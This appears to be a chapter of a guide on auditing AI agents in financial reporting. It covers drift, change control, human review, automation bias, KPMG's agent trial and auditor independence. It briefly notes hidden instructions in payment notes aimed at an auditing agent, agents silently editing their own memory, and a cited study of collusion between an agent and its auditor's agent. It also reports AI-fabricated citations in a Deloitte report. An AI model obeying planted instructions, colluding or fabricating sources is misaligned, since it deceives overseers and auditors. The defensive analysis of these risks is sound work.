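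## Changes, drift and checks after deployment

The distributor's records may show which model version proposed a match in March, but a test of that version is poor evidence of how the agent performed in December if the agent changed in between. Drift is a change in an agent's performance over time, whether from a new model version, new data or a changed business. The case for auditing agents like other controls depends on the assumption that the company knows about and approves changes to them. That assumption is reasonable for changes the company makes itself, but much less so for changes from other sources.

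### Four causes of change

Under ordinary change control, one person requests a change to a system, another approves it, staff test it, and an administrator installs and records it. How much this helps depends on where the change comes from.

| Cause | Example at the distributor | What change control catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An authorised change by the company | The controller lowers the posting threshold from 0.95 to 0.93 | A change without approval or tests | An approved change that works worse than the tests suggested |
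| A vendor's model update | The vendor replaces the model but keeps the product name | The update, if the company has pinned the version or the vendor gives notice | An update that arrives without notice |
| A change in the data or business | A large customer starts paying in instalments | Nothing, because nobody has changed the system | The whole change |
| An agent that alters its own memory or instructions | The agent saves a note that a customer always deducts 2%, and applies it to later payments | An edit to a file that only administrators may change | A note the agent writes with its normal permissions |

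BDO advises auditors to distinguish the risks of AI from the IT general controls around it. Drift caused by new business conditions is a risk of the process itself, so the distributor could pass every test of its change control in a year when its agent got steadily worse.

Agents that change themselves are the least documented of the four causes. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agents could lose critical knowledge as they keep learning, and that some do not track changes made over time. It also asks whether an agent that coordinates others may choose the model for each task, in which case the model could change without anyone releasing a new version. The paper gives no cases or failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are.

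The distributor can avoid most of the difficulty by barring the agent from editing its own instructions and requiring a person to approve each new memory note before the agent can use it. The note about the 2% deduction would then be an authorised change. Comparing the instructions and notes with the last approved copy each night would reveal any unapproved edit.

### Prompts, thresholds and data connections

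Emett wants companies to manage prompts, thresholds and retrieval connectors (the links through which an AI system fetches data) as rigorously as other controlled settings. Each should have a version history, an approval process and a plan for restoring the previous version. Anyone who can change a setting should not approve or review the results.

Change control matters most for prompts, because they look like ordinary text and anyone with access can edit them in a minute. If somebody adds "treat small differences as bank fees" to a reconciliation agent's instructions, the effect could be as large as that of a new program.

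Emett lists "threshold creep" among the risks. Suppose the controller asks for five reductions of 0.01 over a year, and a colleague approves each because it is so small. The threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If the scores are accurate, a match at the threshold is now wrong one time in ten instead of one in twenty. The approver should compare each request with the last fully tested setting, not with the previous month's.

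A data connection can fail even if its settings stay the same. In one of Emett's examples, a carrier changed the format of its data, and fuel surcharges disappeared from a company's cost reports. The company added a nightly check that compares the fields it expects with those it receives.

Emett also wants companies to re-evaluate the risk before a significant change affects operations. For a model update, the distributor could run the old and new versions on the same 1,500 cases with known answers. If the old version gets 15 wrong and the new one 45, the distributor should delay the update. People need to examine only the cases where the versions disagree, which takes much less work than reviewing a fresh sample. But the cases come from past business, so the test cannot show how either version will handle a payment habit that customers adopt next year.

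### COSO's two cases

Two invented cases in Emett involve a change that comes from outside. In the first, the legal team had begun sending low-confidence faxes to people because the contract tool did badly on scanned faxes. Quarterly monitoring then showed that a vendor's update had made the tool worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours.

The update was to the software that turns scans into text, not to a language model, so a company that had pinned only its model version would have missed it. The quick recovery depended on the old version still being available, which a company can't assume when the vendor hosts the software. A quarterly check can leave a fault in place for up to three months, so the team would also need to re-read the contracts the tool had processed since the update.

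In the second case, an AI left out an accrual, an expense that a company records before the bill arrives, when a supplier moved to quarterly bills. The omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. Nobody had changed the software, so there was nothing to approve under change control. The company added alerts for changed billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at every month-end, and variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation.

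The variance analysis that caught the error was an ordinary accounting control that works whatever the cause of an error. A $30,000 bill missing from a month's expenses is large enough to stand out, but the analysis may miss 200 small wrong matches spread over many customers.

### Ongoing monitoring and separate evaluations

COSO's framework divides monitoring into ongoing and separate evaluations. For generative AI, Emett's ongoing measures include accuracy, speed and the number of exceptions. Separate evaluations are periodic and go deeper, with tests on historical and hypothetical data, sessions in which independent people challenge the system, and simulated attacks. Companies need both because a gradual decline may be hard to see in the daily figures.

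Deloitte says "set-and-forget" does not work for AI in financial reporting, and suggests watching transaction volumes, transaction sizes and how often people override the system. Emett also suggests watching for shifts in the distribution of confidence scores. A computer can calculate these measures for all 10,000 bank lines at almost no cost. If the exception queue jumps from 800 items to 1,100, somebody should find out why.

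But these indicators work badly when the agent is confidently wrong. If it treats a customer's instalments as full payments and scores each match at 0.98, the queue doesn't grow and nobody overrides anything. So the distributor still has to check some automatic postings against the bank statement and the customers' accounts.

Audit firms face the same question about their own tools. EY certifies its agents before release and monitors them for drift afterwards, according to Alkan. The FRC gives five reasons why a firm may choose to certify a tool again:

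- Updates to its components or inputs materially alter its performance.
- The firm wants to use it for a materially different purpose.
- Staff observe performance problems.
- Auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies change in a relevant way.
- A certain amount of time has passed.

These triggers make sense for a company too, but the first is partly circular, because nobody knows whether an update has changed performance until someone tests it. The distributor could run its 1,500 known cases after every update and repeat the full approval only if the results get worse. It would probably notice a change in how customers pay only through observed errors or a scheduled recertification, so the time limit should be specific, such as 12 months.

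### How quickly a monthly check notices a change

Suppose staff check 60 randomly chosen automatic postings each month and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors. The agent has been getting 1% of postings wrong. A vendor's update then raises the error rate to 3%, which increases the number of wrong postings from 92 a month to 276.

The chance of an alarm is 100% minus the chances of finding no errors, one error or two. At a 1% error rate, those chances are 54.7%, 33.2% and 9.9%, which leaves about 2%. At 3%, the rate after the update, they are 16.1%, 29.8% and 27.2%, which leaves about 27%. So the alarm will probably not sound in the first month after the update. It takes 3.7 months on average to sound, and there is a 15% chance that it will still be silent after six. Every month of delay adds 184 wrong postings.

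| Check | Alarm at | Chance of alarm at 1% | Chance of alarm at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 postings in one month | 3 errors | 2% | 27% |
| 60 postings in one month | 2 errors | 12% | 54% |
| 300 postings in one month | 7 errors | 3% | 80% |
| 180 postings, pooled from three months | 5 errors | 4% | 63% |

The larger sample helps most, but at ten minutes a posting, it takes 50 hours a month instead of ten. Lowering the alarm threshold to two errors doubles the chance of noticing a problem without adding routine checks, but it causes about three false alarms every two years. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm means only a day or two of further checks.

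Pooling the three months barely improves detection, and its main benefit is fewer false alarms. Three separate monthly checks with the original alarm have a 61% chance of detecting the change by the end of the third month, compared with 63% for the pooled check. The pooled figure applies only once all three months fall after the update. Over three unchanged months, pooling lowers the chance of a false alarm from 7% to 4%.

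Requiring repeated alarms would make problems much harder to detect. In Emett's example of a sales forecast, the company retrains or restores the model when errors exceed the limit for two periods in a row. That may suit a forecast, which the company can compare with actual sales every month. But with the distributor's sample of 60, the chance of an alarm in both of two given months after the update is only 7%.

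None of these alarms can show that the agent meets the controller's limit of 0.2%. The original alarm is silent in 98% of months when the error rate is 1%, five times that limit. The monthly check can detect a large rise in errors, but larger tests are needed to show that the agent is accurate enough.

### Auditing an agent that changed during the year

Suppose the distributor installs a new model version on 1 September. The testing required depends on which opinion the evidence supports. The opinion on ICFR concerns year-end, so the PCAOB lets the auditor skip the superseded version if the new one achieves the same objectives and has run long enough to test. The opinion on the accounts covers the whole year, so an auditor who wants to rely on the agent all year and test the figures less needs evidence about both versions.

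Testing each version separately can take a lot of work. If the auditor wanted 299 tests without error for each version, two versions would need 598. Monthly model updates would raise the total to 3,588 over a year, or about 600 hours of work. At that point, testing the figures directly would probably take less work. Comparing versions side by side can reduce the testing if they agree on almost every case, but the auditor still has to judge how far the old results apply to the new version.

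A version installed as late as 10 December would still post about 6,500 matches by year-end, which is plenty for a sample. But it would have gone through only one month-end, so the auditor would know little about how it handles busy periods. The PCAOB sets no minimum number of days of operation.

Auditors often test controls before year-end and then update the results using what the PCAOB calls roll-forward procedures. The additional evidence they need depends on the control's risk, the earlier results, the time left until year-end and the possibility of significant changes since the test. Asking management may be enough when the risk is low, but it seldom would be for an agent, because management may not know about a vendor's update or a change in a customer's habits. An auditor who tested through September could inspect the record of versions and settings for October to December, compare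 the agent's memory with the earlier copy, and test a new sample of postings.

Reports on a vendor's controls leave a similar gap after the period they cover. If a SOC 1 report runs to 30 June, the auditor has to ask management about later changes at the vendor and any errors in its processing. KPMG adds that standard SOC 1 reports may not address the risks specific to agents, so a company should check whether the report's control objectives cover them.

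### Deficiency or material weakness

When a vendor's bad update causes errors, the distributor's control deficiency is in whatever should have prevented or caught them, not in the update itself. If the distributor had no procedure for vendor updates, the deficiency is in design, and it can be fixed by adding a control. If the distributor had a procedure but staff skipped the test, the deficiency is in operation, and the fix is to make staff follow the procedure.

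To grade the deficiency, the auditor needs to estimate how large the misstatement could be. Suppose each wrong posting understates what customers owe by an average of $150 and nobody corrects it. At a 1% error rate all year, 1,104 wrong postings would add up to $165,600, below the distributor's $200,000 materiality threshold. If the rate rose to 3% from September, the total would be $276,000.

With no other control likely to find the errors, the auditor would have strong grounds to call this a material weakness. Even the original rate is uncomfortably close to one, because severity depends on the misstatement that could occur and $165,600 is only an estimate. The PCAOB does not require the auditor to express the likelihood of a misstatement as a percentage.

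The grade could be lower if another control limited the size of the error. If staff review customer balances each quarter, and tests show that this review reliably keeps uncorrected errors below $60,000, the auditor might report a significant deficiency or something less. But the auditor also assesses deficiencies in combination when they affect the same account. Weak control over updates and a monthly check that rarely detects problems might each seem tolerable but together let a material error through.

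The auditor grades deficiencies as of year-end, so this failure need not make ICFR ineffective if the distributor finds the problem in October, restores the old version and shows that it works until December. The distributor would still need to correct the wrong postings from September and October, and the auditor would have to test those months' figures more heavily.

If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's own controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats this as an indicator of a material weakness. A company that catches its agent's mistakes itself is in a better position, though it may still have a deficiency.

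### What companies have disclosed

No company appears to have publicly blamed an AI system for a material weakness, although a full search of company filings might turn up a case. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports for years ending up to June 2025. Of these, 238 (7%) disclosed at least one material weakness. The five main themes are poor documentation, too few skilled accountants, IT and access problems, weak segregation of duties or control design, and inadequate disclosure controls. KPMG mentions AI only in its commentary, for example as a reason companies need more technical knowledge.

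Nearly three quarters of the S&P 500 called AI a material risk in their annual reports as of August 2025, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026). A risk factor describes something that might go wrong, so it is little evidence of whether a company's controls have failed.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. KPMG's data end before many companies gave agents real work in finance, and most companies still don't use AI for journal entries. Deficiencies less severe than a material weakness go to management and the audit committee and may never become public. Companies may also report an AI failure, such as a vendor's untested model update, under an existing category such as IT. IT problems appeared in 58% of the reports with material weaknesses in 2025, up from 31% in 2021.

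### Plans for when an agent fails

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 leaders questioned between 23 February and 18 March 2026. Nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running agents with access to their data and processes, but only 20% had a tested plan for responding to AI failures. Most leaders (78%) doubted that they could soon pass an audit of their AI governance. The share who were very confident of passing was 7% among organisations still piloting AI and 74% among those that had fully integrated it.

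Grant Thornton, which sells audit and advisory services, overstates these results when it concludes that organisations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass such an audit, since nobody audited the respondents. In its press release, *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging*, the firm cautions that the answers are self-reported and do not show causation. The figure on tested plans is also self-reported, but it is more useful because whether a company has rehearsed a failure is a matter of fact.

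A rehearsal would quickly show that if the controller switched off automatic posting, the queue would grow from 800 items a month to 10,000, far more than the distributor's two accountants can clear. The distributor could keep a fixed rule ready for deposits that match one invoice to the cent, and practise restoring the previous model version. It should also practise listing every match the faulty version posted, since those entries stay in the ledger after the agent stops.

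## Designing human review and oversight

Even when the agent is working normally, the distributor relies on people to catch some of its mistakes. How many they catch depends on when they review its work, what they see and how much time they have.

### Review, authorisation and supervision

The FRC distinguishes review, which means checking a tool's final output, from oversight, which takes place while an agent is still working. Oversight happens at control points, where a person looks at intermediate results, authorises the next step or chooses a different one. A control point can come when a particular result is ready, when the agent is about to take a particular action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

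Oversight includes both authorising single actions and supervising a whole run, which catch different errors.

| Form | At the distributor | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of a finished output | Staff check 60 of last month's automatic postings | Wrong matches in the sample, after they have reached the ledger | Everything outside the sample |
| Authorisation at a control point | An accountant approves a queued match before it is posted | Wrong matches before they reach the ledger | Wrong matches that the agent did not queue |
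| Supervision of a running process | The controller watches the night's postings and can pause the agent | Sudden changes, such as twice the usual number of write-offs | A single wrong match that looks ordinary |

Authorisation can also cause errors. The FRC lists poor human decisions at control points as one reason an agent's output may be deficient. The person may not understand the task, for instance. If an accountant wrongly approves a match to one invoice, the agent treats that invoice as closed and may match the customer's next payment to the wrong invoice too.

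Whether to check an agent's action before or after it happens depends largely on whether the company can undo it. The distributor can reverse a wrong match, so checking a sample later may be enough for small amounts. It can't easily recover a payment to the wrong supplier, so an agent that pays suppliers should need authorisation first. Even reversing a wrong match may not undo all the harm, because the sales team may already have shipped another $40,000 of goods to a customer whose account wrongly looked paid up.

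### How many errors remain after review

A reviewer, like the agent, is a control with an error rate. Suppose the distributor raises the posting threshold so that 1,000 of the month's 10,000 bank lines go to the review queue, and 200 of the agent's 10,000 proposed matches are wrong. The confidence scores are fairly good, so 140 of the 200 wrong matches are in the queue. The accountants catch 80% of those, or 112, and approve the other 28. The 60 wrong matches that weren't queued go straight to the ledger, which then contains 88 errors.

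The number of errors left is *E* × (1 − *s* × *c*), where *E* is the number of wrong proposals, *s* is the share of them that reach the queue, and *c* is the share of queued errors that the reviewer catches. In this example, that is 200 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 88.

| Situation | Wrong items in the queue | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 140 | 80% | 112 | 88 |
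| Perfect reviewer | 140 | 100% | 140 | 60 |
| Hurried reviewer | 140 | 40% | 56 | 144 |
| Scores with no relation to accuracy | 20 | 80% | 16 | 184 |
| Useless scores and a hurried reviewer | 20 | 40% | 8 | 192 |

Poor scores do more damage here than a hurried reviewer. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the queue is in effect a random tenth of the month's lines and contains a tenth of the errors. The accountants do the same work but catch 16 errors instead of 112. They also see one wrong item in 50 instead of one in seven, which probably makes it harder to stay alert.

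The 40% for a hurried reviewer is an assumption, but reviewers could easily be hurried. At ten minutes an item, the queue takes 167 hours a month. If the accountants have only 50 hours, they can spend three minutes on each item.

Even a perfect reviewer leaves 60 errors among the 9,000 automatic postings, an error rate of about 0.67%, which is more than three times the controller's limit of 0.2%. Sending more items to the queue would help only if the scores could be used to find the errors. Another 1,000 items chosen at random from the automatic postings would contain about seven errors. The accountants would catch five or six of them, but their workload would double.

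Reviewers also introduce new errors. If the accountants wrongly change 3% of the 860 correct proposals in the queue, they add about 26 errors, and the total rises from 88 to 114.

The distributor can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in the queue. Ordinary code would have to keep the planted errors out of the ledger. If the accountants catch 40 of 50 planted errors over several months, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. In the example, between 74 and 107 errors would then remain each month. The estimate may be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if the accountants work more carefully because they know about the exercise.

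### Experiments on automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises earlier research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. It distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an accountant approves a bad match. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. The distributor's staff would make an error of omission if they missed a problem because they assumed that anything outside the queue was correct.

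In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task close to bookkeeping. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The safety report adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An accountant whose name is on the approval may therefore be more careful than the participants were, but the effect of extra effort suggests that approval screens should make corrections easy.

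Even expert reviewers can miss AI errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought an AI had given it. The scores were equally wrong under both labels, so the label affected the teachers' judgment.

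The best evidence on accountants comes from real work. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting software. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. The software was still associated with a monthly close 7.5 days faster and 12% more detail in the ledger, so over-reliance did not cancel out the benefits. But more detail does not necessarily mean fewer errors, and the accountants were not randomly assigned to their roles.

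Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, also saw the opposite risk, that less experienced accountants may make too little use of the AI's suggestions. Researchers interested in a similar aversion to AI studied highly experienced auditors at major Dutch firms, who ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers point out that firms now promote the skills these auditors feel least confident about. An auditor who distrusts an agent because of this lack of confidence may reject correct work, which is how the 26 new errors in the earlier example could arise.

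A supervisor may be able to reduce the bias. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes research in which auditors' judgments depended on how sophisticated they believed their data tool was. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had not been sensitive enough to signs of misstatement. The controller could do something similar at no cost by reviewing last month's missed errors with the accountants, though a warning repeated every month may lose its force.

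### Choices in designing the queue

The FRC wants reviewers who are competent to spot the likely faults. Some tools require only accounting expertise, while others need a specialist or someone who knows the company well. The distributor needs a reviewer who knows how its larger customers usually pay. Choi and Xie's findings suggest giving the lowest-scoring items to the more experienced of the two accountants, though the other then gets less practice on hard cases.

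The accountants should see the bank line, the customer's original note and the customer's full account, not just the documents the agent selected. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which an AI's explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The queue should therefore link to the sentence in the note that names the two invoices. Rejecting a match should take no more effort than approving one, because a screen that requires one click to approve and a six-field form to reject encourages the accountants to approve.

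Another choice is whether accountants form their own view before they see the agent's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. The FRC suggests that reviewers could form an independent view of some or all of the output, for example by listing an audit's risks themselves before comparing their list with the AI's. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) doesn't assume that this benefit carries over unchanged to accounting. It warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first answer.

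A compromise would be to hide the agent's proposal on the largest items and on a random tenth of the rest. The accountant would choose the invoices before seeing the agent's choice, then explain any difference. The controller could compare how often the accountants disagree with the agent when they can and can't see its proposal. If they choose different invoices 15% of the time when the proposal is hidden but reject only 3% of similar proposals when they see the proposal first, the gap is a sign of automation bias.

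The rules for sending an item to a person should not depend only on the agent's confidence. In the FRC's contract review example, the model refers a question to a person when its confidence is too low, so a wrong answer with high confidence won't be referred. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* adds that the probability a model assigns to its wording is not the probability that the accounting is right. The distributor could add triggers that ordinary code can apply, such as a customer's first payment, a payment much smaller than usual or a new bank account. It would also need to limit the number of triggers, because a queue of 3,000 items would leave the accountants one minute for each.

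Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. An accountant who sees three wrong matches for one customer should be able to stop automatic posting for that customer without waiting for the controller, since an unnecessary stop adds only a few hours of manual work. Restarting it should require a second person, because a mistaken restart puts more errors in the ledger. The accountant also needs a list of the agent's other postings for that customer and a way to reverse them that keeps both the original entry and the correction in the records.

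### KPMG's trial on a FTSE 250 company

KPMG used all these forms of human involvement in a 2026 trial called Project Exponential. More than 100 agents audited an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed companies, while KPMG staff carried out the normal audit. The agents were KPMG's own, so the trial is not evidence about controls at the company, but it is one of the few publicly described cases of people supervising agents through a whole audit.

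*KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built KPMG's system of AI agents in four months and also operated it. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. According to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026), staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from previous audits, checked the work throughout and signed off on the results. This sign-off was internal to the trial, and KPMG did not use the agents' work to sign off the company's accounts, according to *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* (Daily Pioneer).

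At one point an auditor had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents. A missing match is visible, but if an agent picks the wrong regulation without flagging any doubt, people will catch the error only if they know the rules or have another answer to compare. KPMG had another answer because the normal audit ran alongside the agent's work. A firm that later drops the normal audit to save money loses that comparison.

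*KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the AI-based audit was aligning with the normal one "in most cases". Burnet also said that the agents went deeper than staff in some areas and asked better questions. These are a senior manager's impressions, not counts of what each audit found and missed. "In most cases" could mean 95% agreement or 60%, and the remaining cases could include the ones that matter most.

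KPMG was also reporting on its own tool. KPMG (2026) announced the US launch of its agent-based audit platform on 17 November, a day before reports of the trial appeared. The firm also sells human judgment, so it has an interest in concluding that people remain essential, a view Burnet said the trial had reinforced. The admitted failure and the limits Burnet described are more credible than the praise, because they do less to sell the product. Burnet cautioned that few companies have clean enough data for agents to work on at scale. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, and the results would be far more informative if the firm published how often people overruled the agents and how often they were right to do so.

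### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to conduct an independent assurance review of the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The review was not an audit of accounts, and its errors came from ordinary generative AI tools rather than agents.

Deloitte's team mainly used AI on the system's code, which the department had agreed to after an internal assessment. The problems arose in small tasks at the end. According to the firm's *Deloitte Letter* (2025), later released by the Department of Finance, the team used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The published report cited academic works that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. A welfare academic noticed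 many errors and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry to DEWR prompted the investigation.

Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In its September letter, it said that everyone on the team had received training, including on the importance of checking all output against source materials, and that staff had reviewed the AI's output, correcting some errors but missing others. In its apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both can be true if the team carried out a review but not the one the firm required. The required process needs a better design if staff followed it and still missed the errors, but it needs better enforcement if they skipped part of it.

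The citations were easy to check. Deloitte had given the AI a complete list of sources, so a simple program could have compared each citation in the final version with that list. A person reading for style and sense probably wouldn't notice that a plausible book attributed to a real academic doesn't exist. Companies often reserve careful review for work that seems riskier than formatting footnotes.

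Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, as CFO Dive reports, and the department said the substance of the review still stood. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar case a year later, in which an A$166,000 study for Western Australia on merging universities also cited sources that don't exist. Guardian Australia found that two costs in the study's appendix added up to A$659 million, but the study gave the total as A$399 million. It isn't clear that AI caused the wrong total, but a spreadsheet formula would have caught it.

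### Whether good test results justify lighter review

The FRC holds that less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. The SEC's chief accountant takes a similar view of companies' own systems. There is a good economic argument for this. Suppose a better model cuts the agent's wrong proposals from 200 to 20 a month, and 14 of them are among the 1,000 items in the queue. Careful review still takes 167 hours but catches about 11 errors instead of 112, or one every 15 hours instead of every 1.5. The accountants could probably find bigger problems elsewhere in that time.

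The FRC does not treat good test results as sufficient. In its example of a tool that summarises board minutes, a hypothetical firm considers building a more complex system that might be accurate enough for auditors to stop reading the minutes. The firm decides that current models are too uncertain for this and requires auditors to keep reading them. The tool then saves less time, but it can still help auditors find matters they would have missed.

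The main objection to lighter review is that people stop looking for errors when they rarely find any, and forget how to do work they no longer do. The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to the firm but excludes it from the guidance, which covers only risks to audit quality where a firm uses the tool. This limit keeps the document short but is hard to defend for long, because a loss of expertise will eventually lower audit quality.

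Suppose the distributor cuts back its review, and a year later a vendor's update brings back the 200 wrong proposals. If the accountants still catch 80% of the errors in the queue, 88 errors remain, but if their catch rate has fallen to 40%, 144 remain.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly accountants lose skill when they supervise AI. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments on a related question. They predict, but have not yet shown, that automating work with AI lowers auditors' own motivation for that work and then worsens their judgment, including on a later task. Fieldguide, an audit software vendor, reports that a PCAOB publication on conversations with audit committee chairs raised the risk of complacent auditors, which shows that the concern is common but does not establish that it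 is correct.

The FRC's position is reasonable if the distributor reviews fewer items but still reviews each one properly. With 50 hours a month, the accountants could skim all 1,000 queued items or check 300 of them carefully. If skimming catches 40% of errors and careful checking catches 80%, both approaches catch the same number of errors when the 300 items contain half of the queue's errors. Careful checking also keeps the accountants in practice and gives them time to find out why a match is wrong. The distributor should keep planting errors, because the controller needs a measured catch rate to know whether the accountants are still reviewing items properly. If the rate falls, the distributor should go back to full review.

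### How junior staff learn the work

Bank reconciliation is traditionally a job for new staff, who learn from it how customers pay, what a normal month looks like and how errors arise. If an agent does it, the people supervising agents in ten years may never have reconciled an account themselves. An article from MIT Sloan on Choi and Xie's research raises the question of how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI, but doesn't answer it.

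Audit firms are already changing what they hire for. A KPMG partner named Mackenzie told the Controllers Council that he would no longer hire a graduate to create workpapers, the records of an auditor's tests. He wants someone who can use AI to understand a workpaper's findings, and says that audit know-how will still be "gold". This may well make the first years of the job more interesting, but it is unclear how graduates will gain that know-how if they no longer do the tests. Choi and Xie's results also suggest that new staff are the most likely to accept a doubtful answer from an AI.

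Researchers on the University of Manchester project *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* report in early findings that professional judgment develops through fieldwork, mentoring and client contact as well as technical analysis. If so, removing routine work need not harm training, as long as firms use the time saved for those activities. They may be tempted to cut costs instead, because the savings would appear long before the shortage of capable reviewers.

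Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. This is good advice for experienced reviewers, but new hires can't easily follow it, because reviewing an intern's reconciliation requires knowing where interns go wrong. Most reviewers know that from having been interns themselves.

The distributor could have each new accountant match 20 deposits a week by hand, without seeing the agent's answers, and then review the differences with a senior colleague. At ten minutes per deposit, the matching takes a little over three hours a week. If the deposits are a random sample of all bank lines, the controller also gets about 80 independent checks a month, including some on automatic postings that nobody would otherwise review. The new accountant will sometimes be wrong where the agent was right,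 so the senior colleague has to check each difference against the bank statement and the customer's account before counting it as the agent's error.

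## Auditor independence and what an assurance report can say

The new accountant who matches deposits by hand works for the controller, who is accountable for the agent's errors, so anyone outside the finance department would want evidence from someone who doesn't benefit from a low error count.

### Independence of the person, the firm and the evidence

A person is independent if they have no stake in the result and aren't checking their own work. A firm is independent if it has no financial interest in the client, doesn't rely too heavily on the client's fees, and did not build or run what it audits. Evidence is independent if the people and systems under audit could not have altered it.

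Suppose the audit firm's consultants wrote the reconciliation agent's instructions and recommended the 0.95 threshold. A year later, the firm's auditors must decide whether 0.95 is too low. If they report a deficiency, they criticise their own firm's work, and the distributor may want its money back. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the auditor of a listed company from designing or implementing the company's financial information systems, which would rule out building this agent. Advice is harder to police, because if the firm reviews the distributor's plans and the controller adopts every control it suggests, the auditors will later test something close to their own firm's design.

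An auditing agent can lose its independence because of where it runs. Suppose the audit firm installs its agent on the distributor's servers, under a login that the distributor's administrator creates. The administrator could then see which postings the agent tests, limit what it reads or switch it off. The firm can avoid most of these risks by copying the data to its own systems and getting statements directly from the bank. The copied payment notes could still contain hidden instructions, so the firm has to test its own agent against them too.

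Two agents built on the same model can make the same mistake even if different firms run them on separate servers. If the distributor's agent mistakes a customer's first instalment for a full payment less a discount, the auditor's agent may read the payment note the same way and confirm the match. The audit file would then show two confirmations, but the second would not be independent of the first.

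### A protocol that grades independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that auditors of agents should grade their independence instead of just declaring it. Their protocol has three scales. The first covers who controls the auditor, both the person and the firm. The second covers the substrate, the technical components that the auditor's AI shares with the agent, such as the model, tools, safety filters and hosting. The third covers who could have altered the evidence.

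| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
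| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, fixed checks that anyone can repeat, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to exploit only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it runs the company's model and relies on the agent's own account of its actions.

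The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and their tools, maps who pays and controls whom, compares the components, grades the records and tests the agents. A named person then decides on the opinion, and the report gives all three grades. If a vendor won't disclose its components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander examine an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction that suppresses an exception, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the exception log, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's agent. The last column below gives the lowest chance, across the four faults, that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed.

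| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal audit uses a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| An outside firm uses the same model family on tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal audit uses different AI, fixed checks and the strongest records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
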